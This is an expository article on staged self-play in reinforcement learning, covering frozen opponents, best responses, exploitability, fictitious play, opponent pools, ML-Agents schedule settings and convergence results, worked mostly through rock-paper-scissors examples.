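# Training agents against frozen opponents: staged self-play and overfitting to fixed partners

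## What it means to freeze an opponent, and why trainers do it

Staged self-play is a way of training software agents for games and other tasks in which several agents affect one another's results. In each stage, one agent learns while the others act from saved copies of their policies, which do not change. When the stage ends, the trainer swaps the roles or replaces the old copies with newer ones. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that various forms of self-play have produced strong players of Go, chess, poker and video games.

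In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment, and each receives a reward of 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss, or 0 for a tie. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. In this game the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its policy is just three probabilities, such as 1/2 for rock and 1/4 each for paper and scissors. In a bigger game, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a board position or a camera image and outputs a probability for each available action.

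In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward, without being given the correct moves. It plays many rounds, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. In self-play, the opponent is a copy or a past version of the agent.

Freezing a policy means that its parameters stop being updated while it continues to play. A frozen policy can still act unpredictably and react to its opponent. For example, a frozen rock-paper-scissors player still randomises, and a frozen poker player still bluffs and responds to raises.

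### Why learning together is hard

Suppose players A and B both learn at once, and B currently plays the rock-heavy policy above. If A plays paper, A wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average reward of +1/4, so training pushes A towards paper. But B is now losing to paper, so training pushes B towards scissors, and soon B plays scissors half the time and the other two a quarter each. Paper now earns A an average of −1/4. The rules haven't changed, but the change in B's policy has reversed the sign of paper's average reward, so the experience A collected earlier is now misleading.

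When several agents train together, the consequences of one agent's actions change during training because the other agents are changing. This is called non-stationarity. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) discusses it for independent reinforcement learning, the simplest form of co-training (training in which all sides keep learning). Each independent learner treats the other agents as part of the environment. Many algorithms then lose their guarantee of converging on a good policy, because the proofs assume a fixed environment.

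Freezing the others makes it hold still. The standard model of a single-agent problem is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that do not change. A game has extra inputs, namely the other players' actions. If those players follow a fixed policy, though, one can average their actions out. Write *s* for the state, *a* for the learner's action, *b* for the opponent's action and σ for the opponent's frozen policy. The learner then faces these transition probabilities:

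$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The right-hand side does not change while σ is frozen, so the left-hand side doesn't either. (If the frozen opponent remembers earlier moves, the state must include that memory.) Lanctot and colleagues state the result for games with hidden information. They say that once the other players are fixed, the learner's task reduces to a form of Markov decision process, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The learner still cannot see the opponent's cards, but the odds it faces stay the same throughout the stage.

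Such a problem has a definite target, the best response. This is the policy that scores highest against the given opponent or mixture of opponents:

$$BR(\sigma) = \arg\max_{\pi}\, u(\pi, \sigma)$$

where *u*(π, σ) is the learner's average reward when it plays π against σ. Against the rock-heavy player the best response is to play paper every time, which earns 1/4 a round. In practice training only gets near the best response. It is also the top score that is definite, and more than one policy may reach it. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every policy averages zero, and "always rock" is as much a best response as anything else.

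How much freezing an opponent simplifies training depends on how many agents are still learning. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a team of simulated pursuer drones against one evader. When the evader is frozen, several pursuers still have to learn to work together, so the problem within each episode is cooperative. It becomes a single-agent problem only when one agent is learning.

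### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is good against a particular opponent. Game theory's usual standard for playing well in general is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third at equilibrium.

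In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play comes with a guarantee. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, defines the value *v* of such a game as the average payoff to the first player when both sides play a solution. The first player can secure at least *v* whatever the second does, and the second can hold the first to *v*. Exploitability then measures how far a policy π falls short of that guarantee when it meets the worst possible opponent:

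$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so its value is 0. The rock-heavy policy does worst against constant paper, where it wins a quarter of the rounds and loses half, for an average of −1/4. The policy's exploitability is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4.

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | all do equally well | 0 |
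| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | always paper | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | always scissors | 1 |

A policy with low exploitability won't lose by much on average to any opponent, but it may not win by much either. The uniform policy only breaks even against the rock-heavy player, while always playing paper wins an average of a quarter of a point per round.

### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

This changes when the players' interests are not opposed. In a fully cooperative game, every agent gets the same reward. Lanctot and colleagues use one called *pathfind*, in which two agents in a grid world each score a point once both have reached their destinations. Mixed games fall between these extremes, with interests that partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the textbook example. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each prisoner serves 2 years if both deny the crime and 7 if both confess. If only one confesses,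 that prisoner serves 1 year and the other serves 8.

Freezing turns the learner's problem into a single-agent one in all these settings, but how useful the best response is depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, confessing is the best response to either choice, so an agent trained against any frozen partner learns to confess, and two agents trained that way serve 7 years when they could have served 2. In a cooperative game, the best response can depend on an arbitrary convention. Suppose two agents each pick left or right and score 1 if they match, so that both picking left and both picking right are equilibria. An agent trained with a frozen partner that always goes left will learn to go left and score perfectly, but it will score nothing with a partner that learned to go right. Exploitability does not capture this failure well, because it measures performance against an adversary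 and the new partner is not trying to lower the agent's score.

### Three practices that share the name

People who write that they trained "against a frozen opponent" may mean any of three arrangements, which differ in how long the learner's problem stays the same.

**Opponents fixed for the whole run.** The trainer picks a scripted program, an already trained policy, or a small set of these, and never changes it, so the environment is stationary throughout. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) points out that this practice assumes the chosen opponents represent nearly everything the agent might meet. Researchers rarely justify that assumption formally.

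In **alternating freezes**, one side learns against a frozen copy of the other, then the two exchange roles. Gavin and Bronz describe self-play this way. In a symmetric game, where one policy can play either side, the exchange amounts to copying the learner's parameters into the frozen opponent. The opponent still changes during training, but only in steps, at times the trainer chooses.

A trainer can keep a pool of frozen snapshots, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training, and draw an opponent from it for each episode. Hernandez and colleagues observe that each combination of frozen opponents defines a separate, stationary Markov decision process. As the pool grows, the mixture of these processes changes, which brings back some non-stationarity. The effect is milder than in co-training because the old opponents remain available unchanged.

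The drone work combines these arrangements. The pursuers and the evader train in separate loops, and each side plays half its episodes against the other side's latest frozen policy and half against older policies from the pool. Once the learning side passes a performance threshold against the whole pool, the trainer saves a snapshot of it and starts training the other side.

Lanctot and colleagues write such schemes as a list of the probabilities with which the learner meets each of the opponent's policies, ordered from oldest to newest, with the one still learning last. Independent reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the last entry, (0, …, 0, 1). Iterated best response, where each new policy trains against only the most recent finished one, is (0, …, 1, 0). Fictitious play puts equal weight on every finished policy and none on the one still learning.

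The term "self-play" doesn't by itself indicate whether opponents are frozen. Many researchers use it for what Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, in which every player runs the latest parameters and each update reaches all of them at once, so no opponent is frozen.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice predates the neural networks now trained this way. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that judged board positions with a weighted sum of features, such as piece advantage and mobility, and learned the weights by playing. Samuel first tried having the program learn while playing both sides, but reports that these attempts were relatively unsuccessful. He then split it into two players, Alpha, which adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta, which kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta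 took over Alpha's scoring system, and if Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks (the usual setting), the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck.

In Samuel's own description, a learner played against a frozen copy of itself, and a rule determined when to replace the copy. Hernandez and colleagues contradict this by saying that both players updated a shared evaluation at the same time.

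Under the original rule, a single lucky win could replace Beta's weights with worse ones, so Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games first. Alpha had won 16 and lost 12 of the first 28 games in one series. In the next series, after this and several other changes, it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the first 28. Samuel took the drop in losses as a sign of steadier learning. He cautioned that the two records are not strictly comparable, since Beta updated less often in the second series, partly because a programming error disabled the replacement step for some of the tests.

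The idea of freezing an opponent also has roots in mathematics. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949), a short report for the RAND Corporation, presented procedures for solving games numerically, and in 1951 Brown published the one now known as fictitious play. A player tallies the opponent's past moves, treats the tally as a fixed policy, and plays the best response. Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games this approaches the value of the game. Modern textbooks have both players update at the same time, but *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) points out that Brown had them take turns. In Berger's example of why the order can matter, two players want to match but start out mismatched, and if both switch at once, they are mismatched again.

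### What a fixed opponent teaches

A frozen opponent is easy to learn from because its policy stays fixed, but this also rewards the learner for exploiting its quirks. If the rock-heavy player is frozen, rock earns 0 against it on average, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4, so a learner that plays paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *q* earns (*p* − *q*)/4 a round. Training raises this payoff by driving *p* to 1. A learner that began the stage at the uniform equilibrium policy, with exploitability 0, would end it playing only paper, with exploitability 1, four times that of the opponent it had learned to beat. The algorithm has worked correctly. Being predictable doesn't lower the learner's payoff during the stage, because its only opponent has stopped learning and can't adapt.

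This is a problem, known in the literature as overfitting, only if the agent will later face other opponents. If it will only ever meet that same frozen program, always playing paper is the right answer, and equilibrium play would score a quarter of a point less per round. Hernandez and colleagues warn of overfitting when the set of fixed opponents is too small, and Gavin and Bronz adopted their pool to avoid it.

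Agents can overfit to their partners even when none of them is frozen. Lanctot and colleagues found this in independent learners that were all still learning. An agent that trains with a single learning partner sees only the behaviour that partner settles into, and a pool of dissimilar frozen policies can easily offer more variety.

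## Setting the schedule: who learns, who is frozen, and for how long

Staged training repeats one loop, whatever the game:

1. Initialise a policy for each side, or a single policy if the game is symmetric.
2. Choose the learner and freeze everyone else.
3. Train the learner against the frozen policies.
4. Test the learner, usually by its win rate or a rating.
5. Save a snapshot of it.
6. Swap roles so that the other side learns or, in a symmetric game, replace the frozen opponent with a newer copy.
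7. Return to step 2. Stop when no side improves any more, or when the computing budget runs out.

Some trainers leave out step 4 and save snapshots at regular intervals. The choices at each step determine which opponents the learner faces and how long it has to specialise against them.

### Where the learner starts

A new policy usually starts with random parameters, so its opponent has to suit a beginner. Cohen (2020), in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, points out that an opponent can be too strong for a beginner to improve against, while behavior that beats a very weak opponent may fail against a better one. A frozen copy of the learner avoids both problems because it starts at the same level.

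In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had already learned to run a race alone. On each lap, the policy decides how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for new tyres. The researchers froze this policy and trained only a second network that corrects its decisions when there is a rival on the track. In the first stage, the rival was the solo policy itself, so that the learner would not adapt to a rival whose second network still had random parameters.

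At the start of every later stage, the learner can either continue from its current parameters (a warm start) or go back to random ones (a fresh start). Warm starts take less compute. Lanctot and colleagues note that in complex games, an agent that starts from scratch may have to relearn much of its basic behaviour each time.

Starting each stage with a fresh policy can help because a trained policy may explore too little. For example, a rock-paper-scissors learner might end a stage playing paper almost always and scissors once in a thousand rounds. If the next frozen opponent always plays paper, scissors would win, but the learner plays it too rarely to get much evidence of that. A fresh policy plays scissors in about a third of rounds. A small bonus for varied actions during training reduces this problem without a restart.

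Warm-started agents also keep preferences from their earlier training. All the Formula 1 agents favour soft tyres, and Fieni and colleagues say that this depends strongly on the underlying solo policy, as well as on their model of tyre wear.

### How long a freeze lasts

The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of steps. The trainer knows in advance how much compute training will take, but has to guess how long the learner needs. Another option is to train until the learner stops improving, which Fieni and colleagues describe as the usual form of self-play. This gets the learner closer to a best response, which helps when the aim is to find an opponent's weaknesses. Fieni and colleagues avoid it because it also gives the learner the most time to specialise.

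Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, used three stages to train a simulated car to merge in heavy traffic, where some cars need to move left while others need to move right. The learner kept its parameters from one stage to the next, and the mix of cars around it changed:

| Stage | Rule-based cars | Stage 1 agents | Stage 2 agents | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
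| 1 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | – | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The last column shows that only stage 1 is fully frozen. In the other two stages, 40% of the surrounding cars run the policy that is still learning.

The stage 1 agent merged successfully in 94.8% of 250 trials among rule-based cars. When stage 1 agents replaced half of those cars, its success rate fell to 77.2% and its collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4%. Tang calls this severe overfitting. The stage 2 agent succeeded 91.2% of the time in the same traffic, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Tang argues that a learner surrounded by cars that always yield can benefit from driving very aggressively, which is dangerous among cars that don't.

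The evidence for stage 3 is weaker. Tang's reported improvement from 63% to 98% compares a rule-based car among other rule-based cars with the final agent in traffic that included copies of itself. Among rule-based cars, the stage 1, 2 and 3 agents scored 94.8%, 96.0% and 93.2%. In the stage 2 mix, the stage 2 and stage 3 agents both scored 95.2%. Most of the measurable gain therefore came by the end of stage 2.

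A trainer who keeps a pool of snapshots decides how long the learner faces each opponent and how long the pool stays the same. Fieni and colleagues draw a new opponent for every race. Even so, the learner's problem changes only when the pool or the odds of drawing each member change.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, change opponents less often. They train simulated robots to box, fence, sumo-wrestle and play air hockey, and redraw the opponents every 200 updates of the learner's parameters. They run 4,096 games in parallel in ten groups, each with its own frozen opponent, so a single update can use games against up to ten policies. They add a new snapshot to the opponent pool every 2,000 updates.

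### Dividing the time between two sides

When the two sides have different jobs, one may need fewer training steps than the other to make similar gains, according to Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the documentation for ML-Agents. This toolkit for training agents in games built with the Unity engine lets users give longer turns to the side with the harder task. Developers face the same choice of turn length when they train language models in attacker and defender phases.

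Turns with the same number of steps can give teams unequal time to learn. ML-Agents counts a step for every agent, so a team of two collects steps twice as fast as a team of one. In Unity's example of two strikers against a goalie, a turn of 200,000 steps gives the goalie 200,000 moments of play to learn from but the strikers only 100,000.

A trainer can also base the length of each turn on performance. Gavin and Bronz do this with their drones, training one side until it passes a threshold. A side that is struggling automatically gets more time. If the frozen side is too strong, however, the learner may never pass, so this kind of rule needs a maximum turn length.

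### When a new policy replaces the old one

Always replacing the opponent is simple and never stalls the run, but the new opponent may be worse than the old one. Samuel ran into a version of this problem because one lucky win was enough to replace Beta's weights.

Rho and colleagues tested for regressions only after training. In each of three training runs, they played the final policy, after 70,000 updates, against checkpoints from throughout the run, with 1,000 games per pairing. It won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint. This is evidence that the learner did not get worse at playing against its earlier versions, although opponents from outside the run might still beat it.

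The Formula 1 agents have to pass a test based on Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Fieni and colleagues preferred ratings to rewards because a slower agent can still win if it starts from a good position. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a lesson in an online course, gives the formula for the score that player A should expect against player B, where *R* is a rating and a win counts as 1:

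$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A policy joins the Formula 1 pool when its rating is 10 points above that of the current best agent. Under the rating formula, this lead gives an expected score of about 0.514, barely better than even. A trainer would need nearly 5,000 races to distinguish that score from chance at two standard errors, but training had converged within the first 2,000.

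A lucky result can pass the test. After each game, the winner takes rating points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was, up to a maximum called K. With K at 16, the value Hugging Face gives for master-level players, a single win between two equally rated agents puts the winner 16 points ahead.

Two other rules limit the damage. After saving a policy, the trainer must wait 50 races before saving another. Only the top-ranked agents can serve as opponents, so a policy that entered by luck drops out once its rating falls.

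*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which trains a system to control ten outfield players in a football simulation, has much stricter requirements for saving a policy. After an introductory phase of easier scenarios, each new policy has to pass two tests. It first plays 80% of its games against the latest snapshot and the rest against older ones, until it wins 80% of its games against the latest. It then plays against the whole pool, with more games against the opponents it loses to, and the trainer saves it only when its average win rate over the pool exceeds 80%.

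Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second test matters. If the latest snapshot always plays scissors, a learner that always plays rock beats it every time and passes the first test. If the pool also contains an older snapshot that always plays paper, the learner wins only half its games against the pool and fails the second test.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on tic-tac-toe and a small version of Connect Four. The two-step method learned faster and finished stronger than either step alone, and it beat a version that only played itself. The comparison used three random seeds and supports combining the steps, but it did not vary the 80% threshold.

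DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used a test between these extremes. Its best network so far played both sides of the training games, and a learner trained on the records. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. A network that was merely as strong as the current best would pass about one time in fifty. AlphaZero, its successor, dropped the test and always generated games with the latest network. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, so the test was not essential to strong play, though the two programs also differed in other ways.

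| System | Test for a new policy | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fieni and colleagues | 10 points above the best agent | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | wins over 55% of 400 games against the best network | 35 |
| TiZero | wins 80% against the latest snapshot, then over 80% on average against the pool | about 240 |
| AlphaZero | none | – |
| Rho and colleagues | none; saves every 2,000 updates | – |

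The Elo figures for AlphaGo Zero and TiZero convert win rates with the formula above and ignore draws.

A strict test keeps weak policies out, but it can also stop the pool from growing. Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays each move a third of the time, no learner can win more than a third of the rounds, so an 80% threshold would never let another policy in. A long run without a promotion may therefore mean that the opponent is close to unbeatable, or that the learner is stuck. The Formula 1 trainer ends training when the learner no longer improves against any of the top-ranked agents.

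### A worked schedule in Unity ML-Agents

ML-Agents has five main settings for self-play. Unity lists these defaults and typical ranges:

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| save_steps | learner's steps between snapshots | 20,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| window | number of recent snapshots in the pool | 10 | 5–30 |
| swap_steps | frozen side's steps before its policy changes | 10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
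| play_against_latest_model_ratio | chance of facing the latest policy | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| team_change | learner's steps before another team learns | 5 × save_steps | 4–10 × save_steps |

With the default settings in a symmetric two-player tennis game, the pool holds ten snapshots taken 20,000 steps apart, so the oldest is 9 × 20,000 = 180,000 steps behind the newest. Just before the next save, it is 200,000 steps behind the learner. In a run of 5 million steps, the pool therefore covers at most the last 4% of training. Raising `window` to 30 or tripling `save_steps` would extend the history to 600,000 steps.

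Each opponent stays for 10,000 steps. Because each side has one player, the frozen player's steps and the learner's pass at the same rate, so a turn of 100,000 steps covers ten opponents. On average, five come from the pool and five are the latest policy. The latest policy is also frozen: Unity's code loads a copy of the current parameters at the swap and leaves the copy unchanged until the next swap, when the learner is 10,000 steps ahead.

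How much does the learner play against any one snapshot? At each swap, a given snapshot has a 0.5 × 1/10 = 5% chance of being the opponent. It stays in the pool for 200,000 steps, or 20 swaps, so on average it comes up once and plays for 10,000 steps. Write *r* for the chance of facing the latest policy and *w* for the window. The expected number of steps against each snapshot is then:

$$\frac{1-r}{w} \times w \times \text{save\_steps} = (1-r) \times \text{save\_steps}$$

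Each snapshot gets the same total amount of play whatever the pool size, but a larger pool spreads that play over a longer part of the run.

However, playing time varies widely between snapshots. The chance that a snapshot is never chosen in 20 swaps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so more than a third of the saved policies leave the pool without playing. Setting swap_steps to 2,000 would give 100 swaps in the same period and reduce that chance to 0.6%. Each turn as the opponent would be shorter, but the expected total would still be 10,000 steps.

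Asymmetric games need an adjustment because the teams collect steps at different rates. For *x* swaps of a team's frozen policy during the other team's turn, Unity gives:

$$\text{swap\_steps} = \frac{\text{agents on this team}}{\text{agents on the other team}} \times \frac{\text{team\_change}}{x}$$

With turns of 200,000 steps and four swaps per turn, the goalie's setting is 1/2 × 50,000 = 25,000 and the strikers' is 2 × 50,000 = 100,000. Unity's example file sets the goalie's value to 1,000, far below the documentation's typical range. At that value, if the strikers' turn lasts 200,000 steps, they meet a newly drawn goalie 100 times, which makes their training closer to playing a mixture of goalies than to studying one at a time.

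The pool also works differently here because each side saves snapshots only while it is learning. With the default settings, a side saves five snapshots per turn, so a window of ten covers its last two turns. The problem is worse if a run ends before the first team change, because the side that learned first has then faced only untrained opponents, and Unity's code issues a warning when this happens.

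### How a bad schedule shows in the training curves

Cohen warns that the learner's reward can mislead because it depends on the opponent's skill. An agent that improves at the same pace as its opponents may win half its games throughout training. Cohen recommends tracking the Elo rating, which should rise steadily over a run.

When an opponent stays frozen too long, the win rate tends to follow a sawtooth pattern. It climbs during the stage, flattens near the top, and drops sharply when a new opponent arrives. Unity warns of such losses after a swap. The curves from Tang's driving experiment dip at the start of every stage, when new agents join the traffic.

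A drop in performance against a new opponent doesn't prove overfitting on its own, because the new opponent may be better. A useful check is to have another policy of similar skill play the same opponent. If it does much better than the learner, the learner has probably specialised against its earlier opponent. The remedy is then to shorten the stage or mix in more opponents.

If the opponents change too quickly, the win rate jumps with each new opponent and shows no clear climb between swaps, while the Elo rating fluctuates without rising. Unity says that fast-changing, diverse opponents make learning less stable, but it offers this as tuning guidance, without measurements. Frequent swaps are not always the cause, since the Formula 1 agents learned with a new draw of opponents every race. More likely, the pool's contents change too fast, or the learner faces its own latest policy too often.

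To check whether the schedule is too fast, the trainer can freeze one opponent for an unusually long trial. If the learner now improves against it, the normal schedule was probably too fast. If it still doesn't improve, the opponent may be close to unbeatable, or there may be another problem, such as the reward. Fieni and colleagues found that rewarding only the win destabilised training, so they also rewarded the agent on every lap for its lead over the rival. For adversarial games, Unity instead recommends starting with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and allowing more time for training.

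A steadily rising Elo rating can be misleading when every opponent comes from the same run, because a learner that cycles from paper to scissors to rock beats its latest predecessor each time. Testing the current policy against snapshots from the whole run, including those no longer in the opponent pool, reveals the cycle because the new rock player would lose to the old paper player.

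## Which strategies staged training produces

Such a cycle can appear even when the schedule works as planned. Each stage moves the learner towards a best response to its frozen opponent, so the strategies a run produces depend on the sequence of best responses. In a competitive game, this sequence may lead to stronger play or cycle through the same strategies. When the agents share a reward, it usually settles on fixed strategies, but these may fall well short of the best joint result.

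### Repeated best response

Take rock-paper-scissors again. The trainer freezes a policy that always plays rock, trains a new policy all the way to a best response, freezes that one, and repeats:

| Stage | Frozen opponent | New policy | Score against frozen opponent | Score against the next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | paper | scissors | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | scissors | rock | 1 | −1 |

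Stage 4 repeats stage 1. Every stage ends with a perfect win rate, but the policy it produces loses every round to its successor. Each policy has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible in this game. More training doesn't help, because after 300 stages the newest policy is rock again.

Whether this happens depends on the game. Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if, whenever policy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, if each new policy beats its predecessor, it also beats every earlier policy. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Many larger games have both kinds of structure. In football, accurate passing helps against nearly every team, while the best formation may depend on the opponent's.

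Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, trace these cycles to hidden information and simultaneous moves. They warn that, as a result, a single-agent algorithm in self-play can end with a policy that is as exploitable as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, algorithms that always take the action with the highest estimated value cannot avoid this, because they cannot randomise.

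### Fictitious play

Fictitious play instead trains each new policy against the average of all the finished ones.

Suppose that after *t* rounds the tally contains *r* rocks, *p* papers and *s* scissors. Against the average of these, the three possible replies earn:

$$\text{rock: } \frac{s-p}{t} \qquad \text{paper: } \frac{r-s}{t} \qquad \text{scissors: } \frac{p-r}{t}$$

The largest of the three is the average strategy's worst-case loss, and the move that earns it is the next policy. Starting from rock, the first four rounds go as follows:

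| Round | Policy added | Tally (rock, paper, scissors) | Worst-case loss of the average | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | paper |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | paper |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 | paper or scissors |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 | scissors |

After round 3, paper and scissors tie as the best reply, and this example uses scissors. The average is now much harder to exploit, but each policy in the tally still plays the same move every time and loses 1 to the move that beats it.

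A trainer gets this protection only by deploying the average of the saved policies, rather than the newest policy alone. Rudolph and colleagues describe the direct way, which is to draw one of the saved policies at random at the start of each game and play it to the end. Another way is to train a separate network to imitate the average. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (Qin, Pang and Yu, 2019) describes an earlier system that did this with supervised learning on games played by the best responses.

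The choice at a tie affects how quickly the average improves. If every tie goes to the move that wasn't just played, the worst-case loss is exactly 1/*t* for ever. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the same game with ties going to rock first, then paper, then scissors. Round 4 is then another paper, which leaves a tally of 1, 3, 0 and a worst-case loss of 1/2. The moves come in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and Wang's counts give a loss of

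$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt{t}} \quad \text{when } t = 9, 36, 81, \ldots$$

After 900 rounds of training, the average strategy still loses about 0.022 per game to its worst opponent, compared with 0.0011 under the first rule. Reducing that loss to 0.01 takes roughly 4,400 rounds. A computer can run that many quickly for a three-by-three game, but in a large game each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

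### What the convergence proofs cover

Robinson's 1951 proof shows that in two-player zero-sum games where each player has finitely many moves, the average strategies approach equilibrium play. It does not guarantee this for the latest policy, which in rock-paper-scissors never stops switching between pure moves.

The speed of convergence took far longer to work out. In a game with *m* moves for one player and *n* for the other, Robinson's argument implies that the error after *t* rounds shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/(*m* + *n* − 2)). Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t*. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved a strong form of this conjecture, in which an adversary decides how to break ties. The slow convergence might still have depended on ties, but Wang then constructed a game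 with ten moves per player in which the error shrinks only as *t*^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first round.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026) extended this to a family of games, one for each whole number *k* ≥ 2. They measure error by the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, and show that it shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). Their first game is rock-paper-scissors with one extra move that both players use only at the start.

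| Moves per player | Rate at which the gap shrinks | Total rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | *t*^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 11 | *t*^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 20 | *t*^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| 76 | *t*^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

The researchers also formalised the construction in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. They designed these games to make convergence slow, so the result doesn't show that it is slow in typical games. Still, a trainer can infer little about how many stages will be needed from the fact that training converges in theory.

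Outside zero-sum games, the players' average strategies may never settle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes a counterexample Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, a three-move variation on rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run of the same move gets longer but makes up a shrinking share of all moves played. In Shapley's game, the runs grow in proportion to all previous play, so each new run shifts the average again.

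Play does converge in some other classes of games. Wang mentions games in which one player has only two moves. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) adds potential games, though convergence takes exponential time in the worst case. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any player gains by changing only their own policy. Games with a shared reward are potential games because the reward can serve as this function.

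All these theorems assume that each player finds an exact best response and keeps an exact average. Neural networks only approximate both, so the theorems explain why averaging should help but don't guarantee the result of a particular run.

### Small steps and long turns

A learner approaches a full best response if its stage lasts long enough. Most learners change gradually, and when the steps are small, it matters whether the two sides update together or in turn.

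Matching pennies, a two-move relative of rock-paper-scissors, is simple enough to follow exactly. Two players each show heads or tails. B wins if the coins match, and A wins if they differ. Let *x* be how far A's probability of heads is above one half, and *y* the same for B, so that equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. With stakes of a quarter of a point, B's average gain is the product *xy*. A tries to lower it and B to raise it. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the updates are:

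$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

Squaring and adding these shows that *x*² + *y*² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so the players spiral away from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, they are 2.7 times as far from it after 200 steps as they were at the start, unless one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1 first.

In alternating updates, A moves first while B stays fixed, and then B responds to A's new policy:

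$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_{t+1}$$

The only change is that the second equation now uses the updated value of *x*. The quantity *x*² + *y*² − *ηxy* then stays constant, which for any η below 2 keeps the players on a closed loop around the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the loop's farthest point is about 5% farther from the equilibrium than its nearest. Alternating the updates stops the outward spiral, but the players still don't reach equilibrium. As in fictitious play, only their average over time approaches it.

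In this game, longer turns weaken that advantage, even though they let each learner do better against its frozen opponent. While B stays frozen, A's gradient doesn't change, so a turn of *k* steps has the same effect as a single step of size *k*η. At η = 0.1, turns of ten steps stretch the loop so that its farthest point can be 1.7 times as far from the equilibrium as its nearest. At 20 steps or more, the bound fails and the swings grow until the probabilities reach 0 or 1. The players then jump between all heads and all tails, which is the same as repeated best response.

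Neural networks trained on larger games don't follow these equations exactly. Rudolph and colleagues report that simple policy-gradient methods in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. Extra terms in the training objective can counteract this without using frozen opponents.

### A shared reward: the climbing game

In a cooperative game, the cycle of best responses disappears. The learner and its partner receive the same reward, so a best response cannot lower the joint score. If the number of policies is finite and agents change only when they gain, the policies must eventually stop changing.

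The question is where. In the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, two partners each choose one of three actions and both receive the number in the corresponding cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

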